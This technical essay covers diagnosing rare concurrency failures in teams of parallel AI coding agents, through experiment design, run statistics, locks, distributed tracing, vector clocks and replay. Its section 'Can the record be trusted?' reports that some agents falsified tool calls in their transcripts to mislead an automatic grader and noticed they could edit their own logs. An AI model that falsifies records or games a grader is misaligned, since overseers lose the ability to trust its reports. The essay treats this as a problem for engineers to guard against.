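The total amount of work has to stay fixed when the number of agents running at once changes. In the earlier model, fifty agents carry out ten operations each, or 500 in all. A test with five agents and 50 operations gives every kind of error a tenth as many opportunities, so even random errors would appear in more of the runs with fifty agents. If five agents at a time carry out all 500 operations, random errors are equally common at both settings, but the expected number of stale reads still rises from 0.5 with five agents at a time to 6.1 with fifty.

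The simplest arrangement is to divide the job into fifty parts beforehand, give each part to a new agent, and run the agents either in ten batches of five or all at once. If five agents did ten parts each instead, their conversations would also be longer, which can affect their work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), coding agents that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress on all three tasks than agents that continued one long conversation.

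Dividing the job beforehand also stops the orchestrator from splitting it differently each time. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes two runs of its system, CAID, on the same code base. One run passed 8.7 per cent of the tests and the other passed 34.3 per cent. In the worse run, the manager never assigned a file that was critical to passing the tests.

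The eight conditions should run in random order. If every run with fifty agents happened at night and every run with five agents in the morning, a difference in traffic on the provider's servers would look like an effect of fan-out.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows how the failure rate should change if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Fifty agents instead of five | Starts five seconds apart | Agents told that someone is watching | A person approves each edit |
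|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data conflict | Rises | Little change | No change | Rises or falls, depending on when agents read |
| Overload | Rises | Falls, if the first burst is to blame | No change | Usually falls |
| Changed conduct | Rises, if agents copy or rely on each other | Little change | May change | Usually falls |
| Chance | No change | No change | No change | Falls, if the person spots the error |

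Data conflicts and overload both become more common with fifty agents, and starting them five seconds apart helps to separate the two causes. This spreads the starts over about four minutes, which breaks up the first burst of requests. The agents still work side by side for most of a 40-minute run, so the number of stale reads hardly changes. But the test can miss an overload caused by the agents' steady load. If staggering reduces failures, that doesn't prove overload either, since identical agents that start together may also make identical choices, as in the dining philosophers problem.

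Approval is a poor test by itself because it can reduce failures from any of the four causes.

### Splitting supervision into its parts

When a person must approve the agents' edits, software records the agents' steps, the agents expect a check, the edits have to wait, and the person can reject bad ones. Five versions of the same run can separate these changes if each version after the first adds one of them to the previous version.

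| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No supervision | |
| Silent monitoring | A record of every step, which the agents can't see |
| Announced monitoring | A sentence telling the agents that a person is watching |
| Automatic approval | A wait before each save, as long as a person would take, after which a program accepts every edit |
| Human approval | A person who can reject edits |

If the failure disappears when the agents are monitored without being told, the likely reason is the probe effect, meaning that the monitoring itself changed how the system ran. If it disappears only when the agents are told about the monitoring, they have probably changed their behavior in response. If adding an automatic approval step is enough to stop the failure, the resulting change in timing made the difference. If only human approval stops it, the agents are probably still making the mistake and the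 person is catching it.

Any additional sentence could affect a model, so the runs without announced monitoring need an equally long sentence about something irrelevant. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used such a placebo in a security task where agents had to find a value and use it later. The study ran each version of the task with a hint, with a placebo of the same length, and with no message. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95.4 per cent of runs with the hint and 65.5 per cent with the placebo. The same hint had the opposite effect with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a diagnosis may stop being valid when a team changes its model.

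No published study appears to vary the number of parallel agents and human supervision in the same experiment. Geng and Neubig come closest, but they varied the two in separate experiments, and their supervisor was an agent. On a set of Python libraries, their system, CAID, did better with four engineer agents than with two, and worse with eight. On eight of the libraries, it passed 60.2 per cent of the tests when the manager reviewed every round and 55.1 per cent when the engineers checked their own work, but the reviews made the runs about 64 per cent longer. Vaid also studied team size and a reviewer's verdicts in separate experiments. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varied how people take part in an agent's work and found 13 tasks that succeeded with one form of participation and failed with another. An AI judge attributed seven of these failures to a person stepping in too early and six to redundant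 or distracting input, so supervision can also cause failures.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the failure occurs in 2 per cent of runs. The chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is 0.98 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at 149 runs. Testing eight conditions 149 times each takes 1,192 runs.

In Lyu, Yin and Zhang's study, a run with subagents cost less than $20 if it ended when the main agent declared the task complete, and about $500 if the agents had to continue until a large time budget ran out. At those prices, 1,192 runs would cost less than $24,000 in the first case and about $600,000 in the second. The approvals would be a bigger obstacle, because half of the runs need a person to review 500 edits each, which would take almost 2,500 hours at 30 seconds per edit.

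149 runs per condition would not be enough to compare two conditions reliably. If 2 per cent of runs fail, an engineer should expect about three failures per condition. Three failures in one condition and none in the other would be weak evidence of a difference, because if the failure rates were equal, three failures would all occur in the same condition a quarter of the time.

A factorial experiment has an advantage here, since every run counts towards every comparison. To study fan-out, the engineer can compare all 596 runs with fifty agents to all 596 with five. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents that behave differently from run to run, gives a formula for the number of runs needed on each side. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, it is roughly

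*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the two failure rates and *p* can be taken as their average.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs on each side |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | about 140 |
| 2% and 5% | about 590 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |

The full experiment could therefore only just distinguish a failure rate of 2 per cent from one of 5. Halving the difference *d* roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine rounds of their 500-task benchmark per agent, while one point takes 36. Combining results across conditions can also hide a failure that needs all three factors. If it occurs in 8 per cent of runs in one condition and never in the others, the average across the four conditions with fifty agents is only 2 per cent.

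Pairing the runs can save effort. Shao and colleagues gave the hint and the placebo to agents in identical starting situations, then used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose 100 pairs of runs, with and without a lock, include 12 pairs with different outcomes, and in 10 of those only the run without the lock failed. If the lock had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

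If *n* runs after a repair produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 150 clean runs, the failure could still occur in 2 per cent of runs. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to agents and notes that it requires the number of runs to be chosen in advance and does not cover a new mix of tasks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) shows that a short clean series can be weak evidence that a tool is reliable. The study programmed a tool to fail at random. In 90 series of up to 50 trials, the probability of failure was 0.1 per cent or less, and the tool never failed.

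A series of clean runs is also weak evidence if the check misses many failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before concluding that there was none. If a test suite detects only half of lost updates, 150 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent.

### Cheaper experiments

Few teams can do 1,192 runs to explain one failure. A first step that takes fewer runs is to gradually increase the number of agents running at once while keeping the work the same. For 500 operations, the earlier model predicts 0.5 stale reads with five agents, 1.1 with ten, 2.4 with twenty and 6.1 with fifty. A request limit is more likely to cause a sudden jump in failures, and the rate of random errors should stay the same.

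If the failure is still rare with fifty agents, the engineer can try more agents. Dividing the same work among 200 would make stale reads about four times as common, so a failure that stale reads cause in 2 per cent of runs would occur in about 8 per cent. The engineer would then need 36 runs instead of 149 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar approach to single models. It makes a rare failure more common, measures how often it then occurs, and uses the result to estimate the original rate. It warns against making that estimate by simply extending a line fitted by hand. With agents, there is also a risk that 200 of them may overload a service that can handle 50. The larger team is useful for finding a cause, but its failure rate is a poor guide to the rate with 50 agents.

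Once the failure is common, comparing two conditions may be enough. If it occurs in 30 per cent of runs and a lock reduces this to 5 per cent, about 37 runs with the lock and 37 without should reveal the difference.

Reusing recorded model answers can reduce the cost further when an engineer only needs to test the order of known steps. To check whether a rename between A's read and A's save breaks the program, an engineer can replay both agents' recorded edits and change when each one takes effect. Recordings can't show whether agents behave differently under supervision, because the recorded answers stay the same.

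### Treatments as tests

A *treatment* removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the run as it was. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) uses treatments to debug conventional programs that fail occasionally. Its tool, AID, first compares records of successful and failed runs. For Npgsql, software that connects programs to a database, AID found 14 conditions that were present in every failed run and absent from every successful one, but only three were part of the chain that led to the crash. AID then removed groups of conditions, for example by adding locks or delays, and ran the program several times after each change. After five rounds, it had traced the crash to two threads that used the same variable at once.

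With AID, a single failure under treatment rules out the suspected cause, while a series of successes only supports it. This reasoning relies on the assumption that all the failures have the same cause, which can be false for agents. An agent may call a nonexistent function because of a stale read in one run and because the model made the function up in the next. The engineer therefore has to define the failure narrowly, for example as a call to a function that another agent renamed after the caller had read the file.

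| Treatment | What it should stop | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Save edits one at a time | Two saves that get mixed up | Stale reads and lost updates |
| Lock each file from reading to saving | Stale reads and lost updates | Bad answers from the model |
| Give each agent its own copy | Interference while agents work | Overload, and mismatches after merging |
| Stagger the starts | Overload from the first burst | Most data conflicts |
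| Retry failed requests | Brief rejections and dropped connections | Data conflicts |

The first two treatments are easy to confuse. If all saves go through one queue, agent A's call to `load_user` still breaks, because A read the helper file before B renamed the function. Only a lock held from an agent's read through its write prevents this.

Separate copies are particularly good for distinguishing data conflicts from overload, because they stop agents from overwriting each other's files while fifty agents still send roughly the same requests. Git can create these copies with little overhead as *worktrees*, separate folders that share one project history. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that with worktrees, conflicts arise during merging, when standard tools can detect them, instead of while agents are working, when they silently corrupt files.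 The engineer should count failures before and after merging separately, because a broken function call may appear only after the merge.

Geng and Neubig compared worktrees with a shared folder in which the manager told agents to work on different files. On the Python libraries, the agents scored 59.1 per cent with worktrees and 56.1 per cent with the shared folder, which suggests that instructions alone did not keep the agents' work separate.

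The treatment for an order violation is a rule that one agent must finish before another starts. Yang and colleagues cite the coding system CodeR, which solved 22 per cent of its tasks with a plan containing such rules and 10 per cent without the plan.

A successful retry is not strong evidence of overload, because retries also helped in HiveMind's simulation, where many of the errors were random and did not depend on the number of agents.

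### Why locks and validation suit agents badly

Locks and validation are weaker treatments because they change so much else. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both on pairs of agents and built an alternative. One of their cases ran on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to repair them while agent B prepared a trial copy of one, `geo`, to receive a small share of users at the next release.

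A listed the faulty services before B's copy of `geo` existed. B read the version of `geo` before A repaired it, and made the copy from that bad version. Both agents reported success, even though the bad copy was ready to receive users. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began. Assigning the agents different things to edit would not have helped, because they were already doing so.

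Locking slows down agents that work on the same data. Agents tend to read a lot at the start, and several can hold a read lock on the same item, but none can change it until the others release their locks. If two agents each need to change something the other has read, they deadlock, and the system has to cancel one agent's work and undo its changes. Validation checks for conflicts at the end of a task, and an agent that has one must repeat the whole task. It also assumes that the system can hold back changes until that check, but an agent repairing a live service needs to see the effect of each change before choosing the next.

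CoAgent warns the affected agent and lets it make its own repair:

1. The system gives each agent a rank before it starts. The result should be the same as if the agents had worked one after another in that order.
2. Changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, the system shows it the changes by lower-ranked agents so far and hides those by higher-ranked ones.
3. If a lower-ranked agent later changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, the higher-ranked one receives a notification. It decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part of its work.
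4. If changes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them where necessary. Each tool has to save what it needs for this in advance, such as a copy of a database before deleting it. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, wait until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

Notifications go only from lower to higher ranks because two agents could otherwise keep correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while the other sets *y* to half of *x*. If each reacted to the other's changes, both numbers would keep shrinking.

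Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair and method. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and designed the other to conflict with it. A trial counted as correct if its result matched what the agents would have produced by running one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Time, `geo` case | Correct, `geo` case |
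|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Validation | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of all trials were correct. CoAgent came within 5 per cent of the correctness of running one agent at a time and used about 15 per cent more tokens. In five of its 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Validation led to 0.95 restarts per trial and used 83 per cent more tokens. That increase was far larger than in Khan's experiments, where a rejection usually required one extra answer rather than a repeat of the whole task.

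These pairs were meant to conflict, so the results don't show how much CoAgent would help in ordinary work. With fifty agents, there could also be many more notifications to judge. CoAgent needs tools that declare what they read and change. A general command line doesn't do this, so a second agent builds suitable tools as the workers need them. In a separate test of 71 maintenance tasks, an agent with these tools completed 63, while one with an ordinary command line completed 45. Better tools can therefore improve results even without conflict, so a fair test of concurrency control has to give every method the same tools, as the comparison of the five methods did.

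Lyu, Zhang and colleagues also excluded overload from that comparison by discarding and repeating any trial in which the model provider slowed or interrupted the requests. An engineer who doesn't yet know why the agents fail should keep such runs and count them separately, because overload may be the cause.

Notifications could also serve as a treatment in a diagnosis. In the `geo` case, CoAgent took only a second longer than the agents without coordination, and the first 15 seconds of the two runs were the same, so a change in timing is unlikely to explain the correct result. Locking also produced a correct result, but it suspended agent B for about 21 seconds, and that delay alone could have prevented the collision.

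### Treatments that only shift the timing

Programmers often repair timing faults by adding a delay. *Non Flaky and Nearly Optimal Time based Treatment* (2025) examined 49 tests of web applications that sometimes failed because they didn't wait properly for another operation. In 31 cases, developers had adjusted the waiting time, even when the underlying cause lay elsewhere. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) notes that a longer delay makes such failures less likely without removing their cause. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) examined 53 repaired tests and found five in which the repair had only made the failure rarer.

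A partial repair can easily be mistaken for a complete one. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 per cent of runs and adding a delay reduces this to 2 per cent. The next 30 runs then have a 55 per cent chance of all succeeding, compared with 4 per cent if the delay had made no difference. An engineer who saw 30 successes would be right to conclude that the delay had an effect, but the fault would still be present. Yin, Yuan and colleagues found in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* that 39 per cent of the repairs to concurrency bugs they sampled from large operating systems were incorrect, the highest share among the common types of bug they compared.

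A lock brings the same risk because it both protects a file and makes agents wait. To separate the two effects, the engineer can record how long each agent waits for the lock, then repeat the runs with similar waits but no lock. In those runs, agent A pauses before reading the helper file, but agent B can still rename `load_user` during the two minutes before A saves. If the failure disappears only with the lock, the protection probably prevented it. If it also disappears with the waits alone, the new timing is enough to explain the success, and the collision may return when the model gets faster or the servers get busier.

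## What must be recorded while the agents run?

To repeat a run with the same waits but no lock, an engineer has to know how long each agent waited the first time. Other tests require details such as which version of the helper file agent A had read, or whether the model's server rejected a request. Most of this information is gone once the run ends, so software has to save it while the agents work.

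### Spans and traces

*Distributed tracing* is the usual way to follow one job across many machines. It records each operation as a *span*, with a name, a start time and an end time. Each span also has its own identifier, the identifier of its *parent* (the operation that started it) and the identifier of the whole job. All the spans of one job form a *trace*.

When the orchestrator starts agent A, it sends the job's identifier and the identifier of its own span. The software that runs A copies both into A's span. When A calls a tool or the model, that software passes on the job's identifier and the identifier of A's span. Engineers call these identifiers the trace *context*, which is unrelated to a model's context window. After the run, a program collects the spans from every machine and arranges them in a tree. If a component doesn't pass on the identifiers, everything it starts is missing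 from the tree.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which was meant to run everywhere with little slowdown and no extra work for application programmers. Sigelman and colleagues credit much of its success to putting the measuring code in a few widely used libraries and recording only a sample of the traffic. Putting the code in shared libraries suits agents well, because most of their steps pass through one harness, but sampling can miss the run that an engineer needs.

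### Conventions for AI agents

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the data in traces so that tools from different companies can read the same traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat` (a call to a model). A span can also record the agent's name, the model that answered, the temperature and the number of tokens.

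The conventions also include a count of tokens read from the provider's cache. If their share of the prompt drops sharply, the server may be in the kind of overload that Huang and Liu produced without retries. But Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out. For a request of 20,000 tokens with 95 per cent in the cache, OpenAI's method gives 20,000 and Anthropic's gives 1,000. The conventions call for the total, so the software has to add Anthropic's figures together first.

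Holloran also points out that the span for a model call should include automatic retries. Otherwise, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call. A span that covers four attempts shows the full delay but not the reason for it, so each attempt also needs its own entry.

The conventions are not final. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran wrote that everything in it was still labelled "Development", which means that names can change. Companies use the parent project, OpenTelemetry, anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began publicly testing a feature in October that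 exports agents' traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Other toolkits need their own measuring code, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes as substantial engineering work for each one.

### Why a tree misses the collision

A trace of the renamed function might look like this:

```
invoke_agent orchestrator
├── invoke_agent A
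│   ├── execute_tool read_file
│   ├── chat
│   └── execute_tool write_file
└── invoke_agent B
    ├── execute_tool read_file
    ├── chat
    └── execute_tool write_file
```

The tree shows who called whom, but no line connects the two branches that collided when B changed a file that A had read. OpenTelemetry also allows links between spans in different branches, but the software can add a link only for a connection it has already identified. The standard attributes for an agent's span describe the agent, its model and its settings, but not which version of a file the agent read.

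Start and end times can show whether an agent used out-of-date information, but only if all the times come from one clock. If B's save falls between A's read and A's save, A's information was out of date. However, agents often run on different machines whose clocks disagree.

### Happens-before and vector clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without comparing clocks. One event *happened before* another if any of these conditions holds:

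- Both belong to the same process (here, the same agent), and the first came earlier.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its arrival.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, even if they are an hour apart. Neither could have influenced the other through any channel the record covers.

*Vector clocks*, which Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates to work by Mattern in 1989, express this order in numbers. For a team of agents that shares files, they could work as follows:

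1. The software keeps a list for each agent, with one counter for every agent in the team. All counters start at zero.
2. At each event, the agent's own counter goes up by one.
3. When an agent saves a file or sends a message, the software attaches the agent's current list.
4. When another agent reads that file or message, the software compares the attached list with the reader's, keeps the higher value of each counter, and then adds one to the reader's own.

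One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher than the other event's matching counter and at least one is lower. If each event has at least one counter that is higher than the other's, the events are concurrent.

Suppose the clock on B's machine is 90 seconds slow, and a third agent, C, also needs the renamed function.

| Event | True time | Logged time | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
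|---|---|---|---|
| B reads the helper file | 9:59:30 | 9:58:00 | (0, 1, 0) |
| A reads the helper file | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B saves the rename | 10:01:00 | 9:59:30 | (0, 2, 0) |
| C reads the helper file | 10:01:30 | 10:01:30 | (0, 2, 1) |
| A saves its call to `load_user` | 10:02:00 | 10:02:00 | (2, 0, 0) |

According to the logged times, B renamed the function at 9:59:30, and A and C both read the file after that. C then used the new name, but A used the old one. An engineer would probably conclude that A's model had made a mistake.

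The vector clocks rule this out. C's list includes B's second event, so the rename happened before C's read. A's save, at (2, 0, 0), is concurrent with the rename, at (0, 2, 0), and A's lists all have a zero for B, so A saved its code without any information about the rename.

Concurrent events are usually harmless, because agents constantly edit unrelated files in parallel. A detector should therefore report only cases where one agent changed something that the other had read or also changed. For a single file, version numbers are a simpler way to detect this. A read version 1, but version 2 already existed when A saved. Vector clocks are more useful when information passes through several files and messages, as in the late correction. With fifty agents, each clock is a list of only fifty numbers, which takes far less space than a typical model request.

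Both methods miss a file that an agent opens through a general command line, unless something also records that access. A message that "happened before" an action may have had no effect on it. In the food orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the special request had often reached the ordering agent's inbox but not its context window. The software should therefore count a message as received only when its text enters the model's context.

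### What a useful record holds

Each cause described so far leaves different evidence:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The version of every item that an agent reads or changes | Stale reads and lost updates |
| Complete model requests and answers, with the model's name and settings | Whether the agent had the right information when it made a mistake |
| The time at which each tool's effect occurred | Effects in the wrong order |
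| Every attempt at a request, with any error | Rejections that a successful retry hides |
| Time spent waiting for a server, a lock or a person | Whether an agent was slow or stuck in a queue |
| The number of agents and requests in progress | The load at the moment of the failure |
| Approvals, rejections and the rejected edits | Mistakes that a person caught in supervised runs |
| Software versions and settings | Differences between the failed run and the rerun |

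*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, November 2026), a field study, gives some idea of how much such evidence matters. Pinto followed Claude Code as it investigated eight database incidents in ten days, all in a system that sends marketing messages to hundreds of thousands of customers. Five incidents depended on several activities running at once, and in each of these the agent's first diagnosis was wrong or its first repair failed. The other three had no such false start, though one repair treated only the symptom.

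The agent could read all the code and run it locally, but it saw little of the live system. A person had to run its database queries, and a lock could be gone by the time the answer came back. In one incident, the database logged a full report of a deadlock, including which process held which lock, but the agent had access only to the application's log, where the report was cut short. The agent couldn't find the cause, so it added a retry to help the system survive the deadlock, and the retry introduced a new bug.

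Another incident resembled the collision over `load_user`. An optimisation made the program read a batch of rows earlier, which left more time between reading and writing them. Another process deleted some of the rows before the program updated them.

Pinto concludes that access to the live system limited the agent more than its reasoning did. The incident counts support this only narrowly, since some access was missing in all five incidents and four of them also involved a reasoning error. In one of those four, the setting that slowed the system down was in the code repository all along, but the agent tried six other explanations first. Better support for the conclusion is that evidence from the running system exposed three of the four errors. The agent exposed the other by noticing a contradiction in the code.

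The study can't show whether a stronger model would have needed less evidence. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79 per cent of the calls, and Pinto directed the agent and classified its mistakes. The incidents also came from a conventional database, not a team of agents. Pinto proposes three tools: a safe, read-only way for an agent to query the live database, a system for replaying live traffic, and a "flight recorder" that continuously saves lock waits and complete deadlock reports. The flight recorder would also suit a team of agents, because it would preserve the evidence until somebody investigates.

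### Size and secrets

Complete model requests take up the most space. Suppose each of fifty agents takes 100 steps, and its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Since each step resends the whole conversation, the team's requests add up to about 250 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text. Saving only what each step adds reduces this to about 20 megabytes. But whenever the harness shortens a conversation, the new version must be saved in full, because removing the text may have caused the failure.

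OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, answers and tool arguments unless a developer chooses to record them. Holloran gives three reasons: the text often contains personal data, it can exceed the size limits of many tracing tools, and the company that stores the traces probably restricts access less tightly than the team does for its own database. A team that keeps the default can see that agent A called the model and how many tokens it used, but not which function names were in A's context.

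Even a trace without prompts can contain secrets. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that passed a password to a program on the command line. OpenTelemetry's Java software copied the command line into the trace data, so every span that service sent to an outside monitoring company included the password.

Agents increase the risk of secrets ending up in logs because they read configuration files and may print what they find. Software can replace known secrets with placeholders before it saves the logs. Each secret should have its own placeholder, used every time that secret appears, so that an engineer can still see, for example, that 11 agents shared one account key and therefore one request limit.

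### Which runs to keep

Many companies save only a sample of their traces. The simplest method selects which traces to keep as each job starts. If 20 of a job's 1,000 runs fail and the software keeps a random 1 per cent of traces, there is an 82 per cent chance that it keeps none of the failures. Sampling each worker separately is worse for diagnosing collisions. If the software keeps a tenth of the workers' traces, it keeps both traces from a collision between two workers only 1 per cent of the time.

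*Tail sampling* holds all of a run's spans until the run ends, then keeps every run that had an error or an unusual delay and discards most of the others. If all 20 failures produced an error, it would keep all 20. Tail sampling saves storage but does not reduce the probe effect, because the agents' steps still have to be measured in full during the run.

Tail sampling also misses failures that produce no error. It would probably discard the trace of a lost update, for instance. Imoh (2026) notes in *What Is AI Observability?* that an AI feature can give a wrong answer even though every service behind it reports success.

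To avoid losing silent failures, the team can run its tests on the finished program before the software discards anything, and it can keep a random sample of the apparently successful runs. If ten of the 20 failures were silent, keeping 5 per cent of the apparent successes would give a 40 per cent chance of saving at least one silent failure. The true successes in the sample are useful too, because tools such as AID find causes by comparing failed runs with successful ones.

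Recording can also fail unnoticed. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A vector clock can reveal some missing events because an agent's own counter rises by exactly one at each event. If it jumps from 7 to 9, an event is missing. To detect the loss of an agent's last events, the record also needs an entry that marks the end of the agent's run.

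### Can the record be trusted?

A complete record may still be false. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined after the attack on Hugging Face contained falsified tool calls. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Where agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they said they wanted to mislead the automatic grader, not people, but the changes would also mislead an engineer who relied on the same transcripts.

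The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. They gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments had been reset.

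Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts because they had a second record, the contents of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

Records should be stored where no agent can edit or delete them. Some agents at OpenAI realised that they could change log files in their own environments, but these were not the official record. The official transcripts still contained false entries, so separate storage is not enough if the entries depend on what an agent's own environment reports. The service that carries out an action, such as the file store or the database, should log the action itself and timestamp the entry from its own clock.

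An engineer can then compare the two accounts. If A's transcript shows a read of the helper file and the file store has no record of one, at least one of the accounts is wrong. The comparison is useful even when no agent has any reason to deceive. In Khan's experiment with LangGraph, only the tools' own records could have shown the true order of the effects.

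## Can a failed run be replayed?

*Replay* runs the system again using the record of the failed run. Wherever the system would call a model or a tool, the software returns the recorded result. If an engineer restarted the fifty coding agents without the record, the model would give new answers and the agents' steps would mix in a new order. With a complete record, agent A writes the same broken call to `load_user` every time, and the engineer can stop at any step to inspect it.

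### Record and replay in ordinary software

According to O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, in *To Catch a Failure*, Mozilla built the debugging tool rr to capture rare test failures in its Firefox browser. The tool relies on the fact that a processor nearly always does the same thing when it gets the same instructions and data. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, describe how it works:

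1. While the program runs, rr records whatever could differ next time. This includes the results of requests to the operating system, such as data from a file, and the exact points at which the processor switched from one thread to another.
2. During replay, the program executes its own instructions again. The tool supplies the recorded results and switches threads at the same points, without touching the real files.
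3. The program passes through the same states as before, so the engineer can repeat the failure as often as necessary and even step backwards from it.

Threads that run on several processor cores at once are hard to replay, because tiny differences in timing decide which one reaches shared memory first. To avoid having to record that order, rr runs only one thread at a time.

Four of five test programs took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to run when recorded with rr. The fifth, a software build with up to eight parallel jobs, took 7.85 times as long to record and 11.93 times as long to replay. Restricting the build to one core made it take 3.36 times as long even without rr. The build also started 2,430 processes, and rr's main optimisation does little for short-lived processes, as most of these were.

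There was no low-overhead way to record truly parallel programs for replay. O'Callahan (2017), in *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, calls doing this efficiently a "holy-grail research problem". DoublePlay, one of the best research systems, would at least double the running time of a program that makes good use of many cores.

### Does running one thread at a time hide the fault?

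Many concurrency bugs occur when steps from different threads run in a certain order, even if no two steps run at the same instant. The tool can record such a bug if it switches threads at the right point. It can never record a failure that occurs only because changes to memory reach two cores in different orders.

In practice, rr often missed rare failures. *Introducing rr Chaos Mode* (O'Callahan, 2016) describes one that did not appear in thousands of runs. It happened only if one thread stayed paused while another waited half a second for a timer. During that wait, the first thread was the only one with work to do, so rr always ran it. O'Callahan then added a *chaos mode*, which sometimes holds back randomly chosen threads for up to a few seconds, even if no other thread can run. With it, the failure appeared in several runs out of a thousand.

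Max Hirschhorn of the database company MongoDB tested rr on 18 intermittent test failures. O'Callahan (2019) published the counts in *Experimental Data On Reproducing Intermittent MongoDB Test Failures With rr Chaos Mode*. For six of the failures, the counts cover all three ways of running the test. The table shows how often each failure occurred in 1,000 runs, unless otherwise noted.

| Failure | Without rr | Ordinary rr | Chaos mode |
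|---|---|---|---|
| BF-7588 | 54 | 96 | 193 |
| BF-9958 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| BF-10932 | 0 | 0 | 191 |
| BF-10742 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| BF-8424 | 0 | 1 in 973 | 1 in 232 |
| BF-6346 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these failures became rarer under ordinary rr, and BF-7588 became almost twice as common. Running one thread at a time therefore changes which interleavings occur, which can expose a fault as well as hide it. Chaos mode reproduced nine of the 13 failures that developers could trigger by adding pauses by hand, but none of the five that they couldn't trigger that way.

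A recorder can let agents work in parallel instead of making them take turns. Agents reach shared files through separate tool calls, and the file store can log the order of these calls.

### Replaying a team of agents

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, present SymTrace, a replay tool for teams of agents. It treats each call to a model or a tool as a boundary, much as rr treats requests to the operating system:

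1. During the original run, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool together with the result.
2. It stores which events depended on which others, and separately the order in which they occurred. Both are necessary because the same dependencies can allow several orders.
3. It saves these records with the task, the starting state and the settings.
4. To replay the run, it starts the real agent software again and intercepts each request. If the request has the same position and content as the next one in the record, SymTrace returns the recorded result. Otherwise, it stops and reports the first difference.
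5. At a step that the engineer has chosen, SymTrace stops using the record. It can add an instruction to the next model request, and from then on the models and tools respond live.

The agents' own software still runs during the replayed part and rebuilds its internal state from the recorded results. This works only if the software always responds to the same results in the same way.

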